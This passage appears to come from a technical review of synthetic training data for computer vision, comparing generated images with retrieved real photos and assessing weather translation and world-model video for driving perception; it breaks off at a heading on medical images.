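In *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) instead choose which real photos to edit. Their method, TADA, trains a classifier for a few passes, finds the photos it has not yet learned, and makes new versions of only those by partial noising. Editing 30% of CIFAR-10 or 40% of CIFAR-100 gave higher accuracy than editing every photo. On a dataset of flowers, adding edits of all the photos raised the error rate from 8.55% to 8.92%, while adding edits of only the photos not yet learned lowered it to 8.08%.

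Repeating the hard photos worked less well than adding edited versions of them. With more than two copies of each photo, the classifier memorised accidental details, whereas adding edited versions kept improving CIFAR-10 accuracy up to an expansion factor of five. *Active Generation for Image Classification* (2024) similarly uses misclassified photos as guides for new images. TADA's tests did not involve new conditions, where the hardest source photos may not be the most relevant.

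### What a useful image costs

If only a share u of generated images is worth keeping, each useful image takes 1/u times the compute of generating one. The strictest selection that Askari-Hemmat and colleagues tried kept only the hardest image in 18, so each kept image took 18 times the compute of an ordinary one. Steering the generator towards hard images takes 1.82 times the compute per image, because the classifier must also run during generation. They estimate that steering needed about a fifth of the compute that selection did for similar accuracy. With steering, needing 7.5 times fewer images cuts the total compute for generation to about a quarter, and needing 20 times fewer cuts it to about an eleventh.

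Both methods lowered accuracy when they went too far in seeking images that confuse the classifier, probably because many of the most confusing images are wrong. TADA does not search for such images. Choosing the photos takes a short training run, and generation takes 30% to 40% of the time needed to edit the whole dataset. TADA gets several versions of a photo by saving images from different stages of one denoising run.

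The best share of generated data also depends on the total budget. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, studied this for language models trained partly on rewritten documents. For a model with N parameters, D training tokens (pieces of text), a rewritten share R and a rewriting model with N_r parameters, they put the total computation at

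$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

The second term is the compute used for rewriting. This term becomes relatively smaller as the model being trained grows, and the best share of rewritten text for general web text rose from under 10% to 32% over the range of budgets tested. The same reasoning applies to images, although the percentages don't carry over. Generating images is easier to justify when training takes a lot of compute or when several models can share the images.

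Most of the image experiments used generators from 2022 and 2023. *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) used the much newer Nano Banana Pro and reports steady gains with no sign of levelling off, but over a range of only 50 to 1,400 images. Accuracy on reasoning about images and text rose from 43.9% to 46.1%, which is less than half a percentage point per doubling of the number of images.

### Training generators on their own images

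Diminishing returns are different from model collapse, in which a generator deteriorates because it trains on generated images. The generator stayed fixed in all the scaling experiments above, even in Deliberate Practice, which retrains only the classifier. Azizi and colleagues found that too many generated images can still spread the generator's existing errors to the classifier.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the repeated process with a formula. In round i, the training data are a mixture of real images and images from the current generator,

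$$q_i = \alpha\, p_{\text{data}} + (1-\alpha)\, \hat p^{\,i}$$

where α is the share of fresh real images. A new diffusion model trained on q_i then produces the next generated distribution, so errors from one round become training data for the next.

A much simpler generator shows how this can destroy variety. Suppose it fits a bell curve to 100 numbers, draws the next 100 from that curve, and repeats. A sample's spread around its own average tends to be slightly smaller than the spread of the curve it came from, so the fitted variance falls by an average of 1% per round. After 100 rounds with no fresh data, the expected variance is 37% of the original. If on average a tenth of each sample is real data from the original source, the expected variance levels off at about 95% of the original.

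Real generators can also err in the other direction. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an experiment with artificial data in which the generated distribution spread out further with each round when only 10% of the data were real. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) recounts a 2023 finding by Alemohammad and colleagues that image generators lose quality or variety without enough fresh real data.

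Collapse could still affect developers who never retrain a generator, because generated images are entering the web collections that supply upstream data. A common remedy is to add each round's generated images to the real ones instead of replacing them. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) proposes also selecting the training images by entropy, and reports better image quality. Training on generated data can even produce a better model than the one that generated it. Roberts and colleagues trained language models on a mix of real text and rewrites from a model of the same size, and these did better than models trained on the real text alone.

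## Generated images compared with retrieved real images

Most of the scaling experiments compared generated images with real photos from the same collection as the test images. A developer facing new conditions has no such photos, but may be able to retrieve real images from the generator's training data and use them as a baseline.

### Two differences at once

The generated images that outperformed LAION-2B in the SynCLR study differed from it in subject as well as in origin. Differences in subject can be very large. Geng and colleagues searched the two billion captioned images of LAION-2B for the aircraft models in a standard benchmark and kept 139,000 photos after filtering, or about one in 14,000, whereas almost all the images from a generator prompted with the names of those aircraft would show aircraft.

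The retrieval baseline searches for real images using the same class names given to the generator, so both sets of images cover the same subjects. The same network then trains on equal numbers of images from each set.

### How to find the real images

The simplest search is caption matching, which keeps every image in the upstream data whose caption contains a class name and uses that name as the label. An image whose caption names two classes enters the training set twice, once under each label. Caption matching works well for names that people write in captions, such as "fire lily", but poorly for textures such as "lined". It also can't distinguish crane the bird from crane the machine.

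Nearest-neighbour search uses CLIP's vectors instead of exact words:

1. Compute a CLIP vector for every image and every caption in the upstream data, and build an index for searching them quickly.
2. Turn each class name into several queries, such as "a photo of a crane", and compute their vectors.
3. For each query, find the k images and the k captions with the most similar vectors.
4. Combine the results for all the queries of a class and give them that class as their label.

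Geng and colleagues set k to 2,000, or 500 for ImageNet, aiming for about 10,000 images per class. They tried both kinds of search and kept whichever gave better accuracy on validation images. Caption matching was more accurate for aircraft and flowers, and nearest-neighbour search was more accurate for cars, textures and ImageNet.

The retrieved images need cleaning because a web collection may include copies of the test photos. Geng and colleagues removed images that closely matched test images, along with sexual and other unsafe content. They then kept the 30% of each class that CLIP rated most similar to the class name, up to 10,000 images per class. They applied the same 30% filter to the generated images. As a further check, they removed retrieved images that resembled the benchmarks' training photos, which took out 1.9% on average and hardly changed the results.

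### Adding images to a small dataset

Burg, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, compared retrieval with ten ways of generating images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took a tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photos, and doubled it with images from each method. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch. Their search returned the images in LAION-5B closest to "a photo of" the class, and they discarded any with a low aesthetic score because the generator had not trained on those either. The table shows accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos:

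| Images added | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Source photos, partly noised and denoised without a prompt | 56.3 |
| Generated from "a photo of" the class | 60.1 |
| Generated from CLIP's prompt templates | 60.9 |
| Generated with textual inversion | 61.0 |
| Generated with textual inversion and a fine-tuned generator | 61.2 |
| Retrieved from LAION-5B | 62.6 |
| More ImageNet photos | 70.2 |

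Retrieval beat every generation method but was much less useful than additional ImageNet photos. Some retrieved photos showed the wrong thing, and others differed in style. ImageNet's photos are old and show old desktop computers, but prompting the generator for a desktop computer produced modern ones. Fine-tuning the generator on ImageNet made it produce older computers, which probably explains part of the small gain from fine-tuning.

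The advantage of retrieval almost disappeared when the classifier had more real photos. On the full ImageNet, accuracy was 76.1% without added images, 79.0% with retrieved ones and 78.8% with the best generated ones. On Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, accuracy was 68.4% with retrieved images and 68.2% with images generated from CLIP's templates. Both differences are within the margin of error. On the small dataset, retrieval did better than generation when more images were added. Burg and colleagues estimate that four or five generated images per real one would be needed there to match the effect of one retrieved image per real one.

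Retrieval was also faster, by a factor of 30 according to Burg and colleagues. It took 28.5 hours on a machine without a graphics processor, mostly to download the images, while generation took 867 GPU-hours. But the researchers generated about three times as many images as any one classifier used, so for a single training set the ratio would be closer to ten.

### Five tasks with a pretrained network

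Geng and colleagues took a CLIP network pretrained on LAION-2B and fine-tuned it separately on images for each of five tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flowers. The network had therefore already seen the retrieved photos during pretraining, so any benefit from them came from concentrating on the relevant ones. The generated images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 2, with captions written by the language model Llama 2.

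They measured accuracy in two ways. Zero-shot accuracy tests the fine-tuned network directly. Linear-probe accuracy comes from a probe trained on the benchmark's own labelled photos, so it measures how useful the network's features are to someone who has real data for the task. On aircraft, the results were:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Number | Linear-probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.9 |
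| Generated | 139,000 | 68.7 |
| Generated | 250,000 | 70.7 |
| Generated | 500,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 15,000 | about 72 |
| Retrieved | 139,000 | 82.7 |

It took 33 times as many generated images to match 15,000 retrieved ones on the linear probe. Even then, zero-shot accuracy was 28.9% with the generated images, compared with 39.5% with the retrieved ones. The network evidently learned from the generated images what aircraft look like in general, but not how to tell aircraft models apart.

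Geng and colleagues extrapolate that it would take nearly 5 million generated images to match all 139,000 retrieved photos. That may be optimistic, because going from 139,000 to 250,000 generated images added points at a rate of about 2.4 per doubling. At that rate, matching the photos would take more than 8 million generated images.

Generated images helped most on aircraft. On ImageNet, cars and flowers, they lowered zero-shot accuracy below that of the original network, and generating more images lowered it further. On textures, 110,000 generated images raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but larger sets gave lower accuracy than that. Retrieved photos matched or beat an equal number of generated images on all five tasks and never lowered accuracy below that of the original network.

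Retrieved images also did better than images generated with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.3, and better than images generated from the retrieved photos' own captions or from prompts written by a captioning model. Adding generated aircraft images to the full set of retrieved ones lowered accuracy, so the generated images added nothing useful that the real ones lacked.

### Artefacts and wrong details

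Some of the generated aircraft had blurred edges and similar artefacts, and many had the wrong parts, such as an Airbus A320 with too many engines. To separate these two faults, Geng and colleagues partially noised the retrieved photos and then denoised them with Stable Diffusion. At low edit strengths, this adds the generator's artefacts but leaves the engines and wheels correct.

On aircraft, even the lowest strength reduced accuracy, so artefacts alone do harm. Some of that loss may come from the autoencoder, which lowered accuracy in the experiment by Adamkiewicz and colleagues even without noising. On ImageNet, where classes are broader, accuracy barely fell until the strength reached 0.5.

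Artefacts did not explain the whole gap. Photos edited at a strength of 0.5 had many artefacts but kept the right details, and training on them produced a much better classifier than training on images generated from text. Aircraft photos edited at a strength of 0.6 or more lost those details but still produced a better classifier than the generated images did. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the edited photos keep the composition of the originals.

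Filtering with CLIP doesn't catch these errors. On average, CLIP scored the generated images slightly higher than the retrieved ones. Three generated flute images that were obviously wrong to a person scored 0.263 to 0.285, while a score of 0.249 put a retrieved photo in the top 30% of its class.

### Do the results hold under new conditions?

Neither study shows whether generated images or retrieved real images work better for unseen deployment conditions. Burg and colleagues tested on ordinary ImageNet and Caltech256 photos, and Geng and colleagues left robustness to later work. Both groups also used validation images from the benchmark to make choices, which a developer facing unseen conditions could not do.

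Udandarao, Albanie and Gupta (2022), in *SuS-X*, had earlier included two shifted test sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, among 19 datasets. They did not train the network at all. They gave CLIP a small labelled set of generated or retrieved images for each task. Each test image was then compared with this set, and the labels of the most similar images adjusted CLIP's prediction. Accuracies are in percent:

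| Images in the labelled set | Average of 19 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Satellite photos | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with detailed text prompts | 55.76 | 61.17 | 35.85 | 37.06 | 47.46 |
| Generated by Stable Diffusion | 56.73 | 61.76 | 36.30 | 45.57 | 50.59 |
| Retrieved from LAION-5B | 56.87 | 62.10 | 37.83 | 44.23 | 49.23 |

Retrieval was slightly ahead on both shifted sets, and generation on satellite photos and textures. Generation led on satellite photos only with CLIP; with two other vision-language models, TCL and BLIP, retrieval won there by 8.2 and 6.3 points. Generation kept its lead on textures, perhaps because web photos match that benchmark poorly. *Few-Shot Recognition via Stage-Wise Retrieval-Augmented Finetuning* (2024) observes that retrieved photos often show the texture in only part of the picture, while in the benchmark's photos the texture fills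 almost the whole picture.

*SuS-X* used search queries for photos, even when the test images were sketches. When Yuan and colleagues named the styles in their prompts, images generated from text beat retrieved ones on three of four benchmarks.

Naming the condition in a search doesn't guarantee the right images either. *From Categories to Classifiers* (2023) shows that a web search for sketches returns line drawings and detailed studies, while "sketch" in PACS means a quick drawing. The paper also trained a CIFAR-100 classifier on web photos. CIFAR-100 images are only 32 pixels wide, and shrinking the web photos to that size raised accuracy from 30.3% to 38.7%. A developer who knows how the target images differ from retrieved photos can therefore sometimes correct the photos with a conventional operation such as resizing.

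Generated images did better in *GenOL* (Seo, Cho and colleagues, 2024), which tested a classifier that learns new classes from their names as they arrive. A language model wrote the prompts and was shown its earlier ones so that it wouldn't repeat them. Several generators made the images, and a selection step favoured unusual ones, such as those with varied backgrounds or viewpoints. On PACS styles outside the training conditions, accuracy averaged over the course of learning was 9% higher than with images from a web search and 13% higher than with manually labelled ones. The selection step was needed, because an equal mix of images from all the generators did worse than images from a single generator. But the comparison used a web search rather than a search of the generators' training data, so the result doesn't isolate what generation added.

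Knowledge of the target conditions can also make synthetic images more useful for training than the real images they were made from. *SynGallery* (2026) takes studio photographs of paintings and renders each painting from several viewpoints in a gallery. A model trained on 12,403 renders scored 73.47 on a measure of how well it recognises individual paintings, compared with 67.18 for a model trained on the same number of studio photographs. When the test also included objects outside the set of known paintings, a model trained only on a larger set of renders scored slightly lower than one trained on the full database of 397,000 real images (34.38 against 35.97). The renders did not include examples of such objects.

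### When the search finds too little

Retrieval can't produce more images than the upstream data contain. Burg and colleagues had to leave out ten ImageNet classes because the search returned too few photos of them. The shortage is much worse for combinations than for single subjects. Suppose one caption in 10,000 mentions fog and one in 100,000 mentions a particular type of tram. If the two are unrelated, about two captions in two billion mention both.

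Geng and colleagues see such gaps as the most promising use for generated images, but a generator may fail for the same reason that the search does. According to *RADIANCE* (2026), when a combination is almost absent from the training data, the object's usual appearance tends to suppress the unusual attribute, so a prompt for a dolphin with thorns can produce an ordinary dolphin. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a generator that could make black-and-white images of other things but struggled with black-and-white rainbows. A developer targeting a rare condition has to check whether the generated images show it at all.

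One way around this is to guide the generator with real images. *ImageRAG* (2025) uses a vision-language model to identify what is missing from a generated image, writes captions for the missing parts and retrieves matching real images as references. These references helped SDXL, FLUX and OmniGen generate rare ImageNet, bird and wildlife classes that they had generated poorly without them. The paper evaluated only the generated images themselves, so it remains unclear whether training on them would produce a better classifier than training on the retrieved references.

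Geng and colleagues also cite work by Zhou, Sahak and Ba, who adapted Stable Diffusion with real medical images. A classifier trained on the adapted model's output did better than one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. The generator's advantage may have come from the added medical images, which the retrieval baseline lacked but could have included.

### Access to the upstream data

A fair retrieval baseline needs the generator's training data, which are often unavailable. When Geng and colleagues did their work, Stable Diffusion was the only modern text-to-image model with public training data. Even those data have become harder to use. The original release of LAION-5B is no longer available because of concerns about child sexual abuse material and other unsafe content. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a filtered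 substitute and notes that a large portion of the images are no longer at their web addresses.

Caption matching may not work on newer collections. More than 90% of the 220 million images used to train *LLaDA-Image* (2026) have no caption, so a developer would have to search by image content with a model such as CLIP.

These obstacles make it hard to repeat the comparison with current generators. Adamkiewicz and colleagues' results give little reason to expect newer models to close the gap when prompted with class names alone. For example, a classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large reached 28.2% accuracy, while one trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium reached 38.9%. For a developer who can't search the upstream data, the practical alternative to generating images is to use real photos from an ordinary web search.

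## Driving images in fog, rain, snow and night, and from simulators

Real photos of foggy streets are easy to find online, but they lack the pixel labels needed to train a segmentation network. Researchers therefore often start with labeled images, either clear-day photos or simulator output, and translate them into the target conditions.

The old labels stay correct only if the translation keeps everything they describe. Each pixel must keep its class for segmentation, while detection requires that every box still contain the right object and that no new objects appear outside the boxes. Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RealWeather* that altered lanes or vehicle identities make a translated video useless for training.

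Even a faithful translation can make some labels wrong. Snow may cover a lane marking that the label map shows. If the label is a driving action, the weather may also change which action is correct. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) left out rain and snow because a slippery road can require different steering.

### CycleGAN and its blind spots

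Without matched photos of the same traffic, a translator usually has to learn from two separate collections. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, does this with two generators. G turns day photos into night photos, and F turns night photos into day photos. Each has its own discriminator and the usual adversarial loss of a GAN, except that it starts from a photo instead of random noise. This loss alone would let G turn every day photo into an unrelated night scene. CycleGAN therefore adds a cycle-consistency loss, which requires each day photo x and night photo n to return to its original state after a round trip:

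$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cyc}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{n}\lVert G(F(n)) - n\rVert_1$$

A small pedestrian can disappear from the image while both losses stay low. The adversarial loss doesn't penalise this, because an empty pavement at night looks realistic. If the night collection contains fewer pedestrians than the day collection, removing some even makes the output more typical of the night images.

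The cycle loss penalises G very little for erasing a distant pedestrian. A pedestrian of 20×50 pixels fills about 0.05% of a Cityscapes image. If the round trip restored none of those pixels and each was wrong by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average error would rise by only 0.00014. G can also leave a trace too faint for people to notice, from which F redraws the pedestrian. The loss is then almost zero, even though no pedestrian is visible in the night image.

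False lamps can appear for a similar reason. Night photos usually contain lamps, so adding one makes the output more convincing. F learns to erase lamps, so the round trip still ends at the original photo. However, the label map still has "sky" where the night image now shows a light.

CyCADA, a method from 2018, adds a semantic consistency loss. It first trains a network f on the labelled source data and freezes it. G then has to produce images in which f predicts the same classes as before:

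$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{CE}\big(f(G(x)),\, \hat y(x)\big)\big]$$

Here ŷ(x) is the class that f predicts for the original photo, and CE is the cross-entropy loss. A similar term applies to F. If f classifies each pixel, removing a pedestrian that f recognised raises the loss. The term doesn't protect a pedestrian that f missed, however, and f may misclassify a night image that has nothing wrong with it if it was trained on daytime photos.

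Methods descended from CycleGAN are still used. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) uses one of them, CycleGAN-Turbo, to turn clear-weather street photos into rainy and snowy ones. The generated images fill gaps in test sets and are not used for training.

### Fog follows a formula

Fog doesn't require a learned generator. It weakens the light from each object and adds scattered light of its own, and both effects depend on distance. If J is a pixel's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance in metres and b the fog's density, then the new brightness is

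$$I = Jt + A(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-bd}$$

The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Take two equally dark cars with J = 0.2, in fog with A = 0.8 and b = 0.03 per metre, which limits visibility to roughly 100 metres:

| | Distance | Transmission | New brightness | Contrast with the fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near car | 10 m | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Far car | 80 m | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

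In clear air, both cars would differ in brightness by 0.6 from a background of 0.8. In fog, the near car keeps about three quarters of that contrast and the far car less than a tenth. Adding fog doesn't move anything in the image, so all boxes and pixel labels stay in place. The developer needs only a depth map and two constants, and can vary b to make the fog thicker or thinner.

The formula assumes even fog and leaves out the glow around headlights. It can also make labels too hard to learn. A third such car at 200 metres would differ from the fog by 0.0015, less than one step of an ordinary 256-level image, so the label would mark a car that the image doesn't show.

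*IG-Diff* (2026), a paper on restoring night photos, describes similar models for rain, snow and drops on the lens. For lens drops, the program masks out part of the clean image and adds the drops' own light. These models are less complete than the one for fog, because rain also wets the road, which then reflects its surroundings.

### Night has to be invented

A daytime photo contains most of the information the fog formula needs, but it lacks much of what is needed to produce a night image. Most of the light at night comes from street lamps, windows and headlights, which are usually off by day. A generator has to fill in which lamps are on, what colour they are, which objects they light up and where they reflect. The photo doesn't show which of the many plausible answers is right.

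Ning and colleagues trained an image translator on fog, rain and snow. When prompted for night, it darkened scenes and added headlight effects, but they tested this only by looking at examples. Experiments with ACDC gave discouraging results on whether such invented lights help a downstream model.

### WeatherDG

Qian, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *WeatherDG*, generated new street scenes in bad weather instead of translating existing images. Plain Stable Diffusion is poorly suited to this. It drew cars from above and people as sketches, and for "rider" it produced a surfer. The team fine-tuned it on patches cropped from a single Cityscapes photo, which taught it the usual view from a car.

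A language model then wrote each prompt in three steps. It first picked an object, favouring rare ones such as motorcycles. Next, it added weather and a time of day, choosing the conditions in equal shares. Finally, it expanded this into a scene with details such as an overcast sky and raindrops on the pavement.

The resulting images had no pixel labels, so Qian and colleagues used unsupervised domain adaptation methods, with Cityscapes as the labelled source and the generated images in place of unlabelled target photos. These methods use the segmenter's own predictions as provisional labels for the unlabelled images. Misplaced objects are less of a problem because the images don't have to match existing label maps, but the segmenter can reinforce its own mistakes.

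They tested on ACDC, on the varied American driving dataset BDD100K, and on 50 night images from Dark Zurich. These are the mIoU scores with a MiT-B5 network. HRDA and MIC are two of the adaptation methods, here also trained without any generated images:

| Training | ACDC | BDD100K | Dark Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, ordinary training | 44.6 | 44.7 | 18.7 |
| Cityscapes, HRDA | 46.3 | 49.8 | 25.8 |
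| Cityscapes, MIC | 50.0 | 53.1 | 21.5 |
| Cityscapes and generated images, HRDA | 60.2 | 57.4 | 35.3 |

On ACDC, generated images raised HRDA's score by 13.9 points. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick, 2025) lists scores of 56 to 65 for HRDA and an older relative, DAFormer, when they adapt to real unlabelled ACDC photos. With WeatherDG's images, HRDA scored 60.2 and DAFormer 53.3. Generated images therefore seem to provide much of the benefit of unlabelled target photos, although the two sets of scores come from different ACDC test images.

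The advantage was much smaller with an older network, ResNet-50. WeatherDG scored 45.2 on ACDC, an adverse-weather dataset, compared with 43.8 for the best method without generated images. On BDD100K, it scored 3.3 points below another method that didn't use them. WeatherDG also benefited slightly from knowledge of the target, because the frequencies it used to pick rare objects came from ACDC's labels.

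WeatherDG with HRDA improved on ordinary Cityscapes training most at night, where the score rose from 19.6 to 38.7, but night remained by far the hardest condition. Scores rose from 61.9 to 75.9 in fog, from 47.8 to 64.6 in rain and from 49.9 to 59.7 in snow.

Detailed prompts helped more than fine-tuning. With DAFormer on ACDC, the full prompt chain added 2.5 points and fine-tuning added 0.9. Scores rose substantially as the number of generated images grew from 10 to 1,000, then levelled off. On Dark Zurich, more images helped much less. A developer using this method could therefore stop at about a thousand images, and would probably gain more by improving the night scenes than by adding more.

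### Matched pairs from a simulator

A simulator can provide what photography can't, the same traffic in two kinds of weather. Shapiro and colleagues, who work at Bosch, used this to train a translator in three steps:

1. They recorded drives in clear weather in CARLA, an open driving simulator, then replayed them in fog, rain and night with every car and pedestrian in the same place.
2. A diffusion model redrew the simulated images to make them more realistic and to add snow, which CARLA lacks. They then blended each result with the simulated original. The blend took 90% of its pixel values from the diffusion model for buildings and sky, but only 30% for pedestrians and 10% for cars and traffic lights, where invented details would do the most damage.
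3. A GAN learned from the pairs to turn clear images into adverse ones. They then applied it to real clear-day photos from ACDC and reused the labels.

When a GAN is trained on matched pairs, its output can be compared with the correct image, so a pedestrian missing from the output counts as an error. CycleGAN trains on unpaired images, so it has no correct image for this comparison.

For segmentation, they fine-tuned REIN, which builds on a large pretrained network. The source data were ACDC's own clear-day photos, so the model already knew the cameras and the region, and the experiment came closer than most to isolating the weather. The final training set combined generated images with conventional augmentation made by hand for each condition. The table gives mIoU, averaged over ten runs:

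| Added to the clear photos | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| Conventional augmentation | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
| Conventional augmentation and generated images | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Real photos of all conditions | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |

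Conventional augmentation alone gained 2.80 points at night, more than the 2.67-point gain that Shapiro and colleagues emphasise. The augmentation darkened the photo, muted its colours, shifted them away from blue and covered the sky with a haze, but added no lamps. Generated images brought no benefit beyond that of conventional augmentation in any of the four bad conditions. Their whole advantage came from clear weather, which Shapiro and colleagues think may reflect the high ratio of synthetic images to real ones.

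This result also makes WeatherDG's large gain at night harder to interpret. Qian and colleagues' tables include no comparison with hand-darkened photos, so much simpler images might have produced part of the gain.

In object detection, the GAN did slightly better than conventional augmentation, with an average precision of 33.02 against 32.51 over all conditions. Adding the diffusion step lowered the GAN's score to about 32.2. Training directly on the simulated images gave only 29.89, so the simulator was more useful for training a translator than as a source of training images. Training on real photos of all conditions gave 36.43.

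Shapiro and colleagues also trained the detector on one condition at a time. Its score at night was 24.50 with real night photos added and 21.34 with generated night images, no better than the 21.53 it got with real photos of rain. The generated images evidently taught the detector little that was specific to night.

The paper describes its method as needing no target data, apart from 20 unlabelled photos of each condition used to match colours. But it also uses detection scores on ACDC to choose between versions of the method.

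### Checking edited scenes

A program can check whether an edited image still fits its labels. Baresi and colleagues run a segmentation network on driving-simulator images before and after editing and compare the two road areas. They discard the edit if the similarity score is below 0.9, where 1 means identical. The check rejected about 48% of edits by InstructPix2Pix and less than 1% of edits that inpainted everything except the road. The check rejected 12% when a further step partially noised and redrew the whole inpainted image.

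To test the check itself, they asked people whether the road had the same shape in both images. For the 87 pairs on which people agreed:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the edit | 48 | 3 |
| Check rejected the edit | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report a 3% error rate, counting wrongly accepted edits as a share of all 87 pairs. The check accepted 3 of the 23 edits that had changed the road (13%) and rejected a quarter of the good edits. This is a reasonable balance for training data, since a developer can generate replacements for rejected images, while wrong labels do direct harm.

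Comparing road areas can't detect a missing pedestrian. For city scenes, Baresi and colleagues extended the check to pedestrians, vehicles, signs and traffic lights. Such a check also depends on the segmentation network, which may miss a pedestrian who is hard to see in the dark.

Ning and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used a similar comparison to train their video translator, rewarding it when the masks of lanes, pedestrians and vehicles overlapped before and after translation. Masks become unreliable in bad weather, so they gave this reward only while the model ran without a weather prompt and left the weather mostly unchanged. Average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69, but the masks after translation still differ noticeably from the originals.

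Baresi and colleagues edited images mainly to test driving systems, but they also retrained four lane-keeping systems on a mix of original and edited images. In the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions, crashes and departures from the lane fell by 35.2% on average, and by up to 81.7% in fog. They compared the retrained systems only with the same systems before retraining, so part of the gain may come from the extra training.

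### Video built from maps and boxes

A developer can start from the labels and generate an image to match them, rather than edit an existing image and risk making its labels wrong. Driving world models generate video this way. Many take a road map and 3D boxes around all vehicles and pedestrians, and generate what the car's cameras would record.

NVIDIA's *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) presents one such model, a version of Cosmos-Transfer2.5 for driving. NVIDIA also used the general version to vary robot training scenes. The program draws lanes, traffic lights and colour-coded boxes as each of seven cameras would see them. The model turns these drawings into seven matching videos, and a text prompt can describe the weather and time of day. To teach the model to follow the drawings, NVIDIA used 140,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each.

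NVIDIA measured how well the videos followed the drawings by running existing detectors on 1,000 test clips and comparing the results with human labels for the corresponding real clips. LET-AP is a form of average precision for 3D boxes that tolerates errors in estimated distance, which cameras measure poorly.

| Video | Boxes (LET-AP) | Lanes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| From the previous model, Cosmos-Transfer1 | 0.243 | 0.604 |
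| From Cosmos-Transfer2.5 | 0.394 | 0.637 |
| Real | 0.476 | 0.637 |

The detector makes mistakes even on real video, where it scores 0.476, so that score is the level to aim for. Cosmos-Transfer2.5 reached 83% of the real-video score for boxes and all of it for lanes. The generated video therefore matches its labels closely for lanes and clearly less well for vehicles and pedestrians. Some of the gap may come from objects that the model left out or misplaced, and some from objects in the right place that look too unusual for the detector to recognize.

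None of this measures training gain, because NVIDIA trained no detector on the generated videos. A world model that generated only ordinary cars in good light could score as well as real video while adding nothing that the source data lacked. A correctly labelled video of dense fog would score badly because the detector would miss most of the cars, yet training on that video might be just what would improve the detector. *WorldLens* (2025) runs the same kind of test on several tasks and calls the result "downstream task utility", which readers could easily mistake for training gain.

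Newer world models have improved how the video looks more than how well it matches its labels. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) compares two new models with a single-camera version of Cosmos-Transfer2.5. On a scale of 1 to 3, people rated the new videos at 2.82 and 2.86 for quality, up from 2.59. The score for how well moving objects matched the boxes rose only from 0.62 to 0.67 at best, and the score for fixed objects stayed at about 0.41.

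### Does generated driving video improve training?

*Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier studies had overstated the benefit of generated video. Those studies typically trained a detector on generated video first and then on real video, which gave it twice as much training as the real-only baseline. On nuScenes, a six-camera dataset, doubling the training on real data alone raised mAP from 34.5 to 38.4. Two earlier world models, Panacea and SubjectDrive, had reached 37.1 and 38.1 with the same total amount of training, so their generated videos gave no improvement over real data alone.

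Zeng and colleagues' own method, Dream4Drive, inserts new objects into real video. It places a 3D model of a vehicle, for example, at a chosen position, and a world model redraws the scene with suitable shadows and reflections. They added 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones. A simpler version pasted in the 3D models without redrawing anything. The table gives mAP at a higher resolution than in the earlier comparison:

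| Amount of training | Real only | Objects pasted in | Dream4Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.1 | 40.1 | 40.7 |
| Double | 42.2 | 42.9 | 43.6 |
| Triple | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.5 |

The gain from Dream4Drive shrank from 4.6 points to 1.4 as training grew longer. With normal training, pasting produced most of the gain, so the new objects mattered more than the generator. When training was three times as long, only the redrawn scenes still helped. Zeng and colleagues conclude that adding objects improves detection but generating new versions of existing layouts does not. This may not apply to weather translators, which also reuse existing layouts, because the test set wasn't restricted to bad weather, where a change of appearance should matter more.

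*FrozenDrive* (2026) tests this more directly. It divides nuScenes into normal, rainy and night scenes, turns some of the normal training scenes into rain or night, and evaluates on the real rainy and night scenes. At night, a driving system trained with these images detected objects and mapped the road better than one trained on normal scenes alone, and made smaller planning errors. It also did better than systems trained with hand-made filters or with images from two other generators. Shapiro and colleagues, by contrast, found that hand-made darkening worked just as well. The generator, the task or the quality of the hand-made filters could explain the difference.

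The generator's training data also affect what such tests can establish. *AutoAWG* (2026) presents a model that edits ordinary driving video to show fog, rain, snow or night. The model was trained on a few thousand ACDC images and several hundred nuScenes videos, so ACDC would not be a test of unseen conditions for a segmenter trained on the model's output.

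## Medical images from other scanners and of rare conditions

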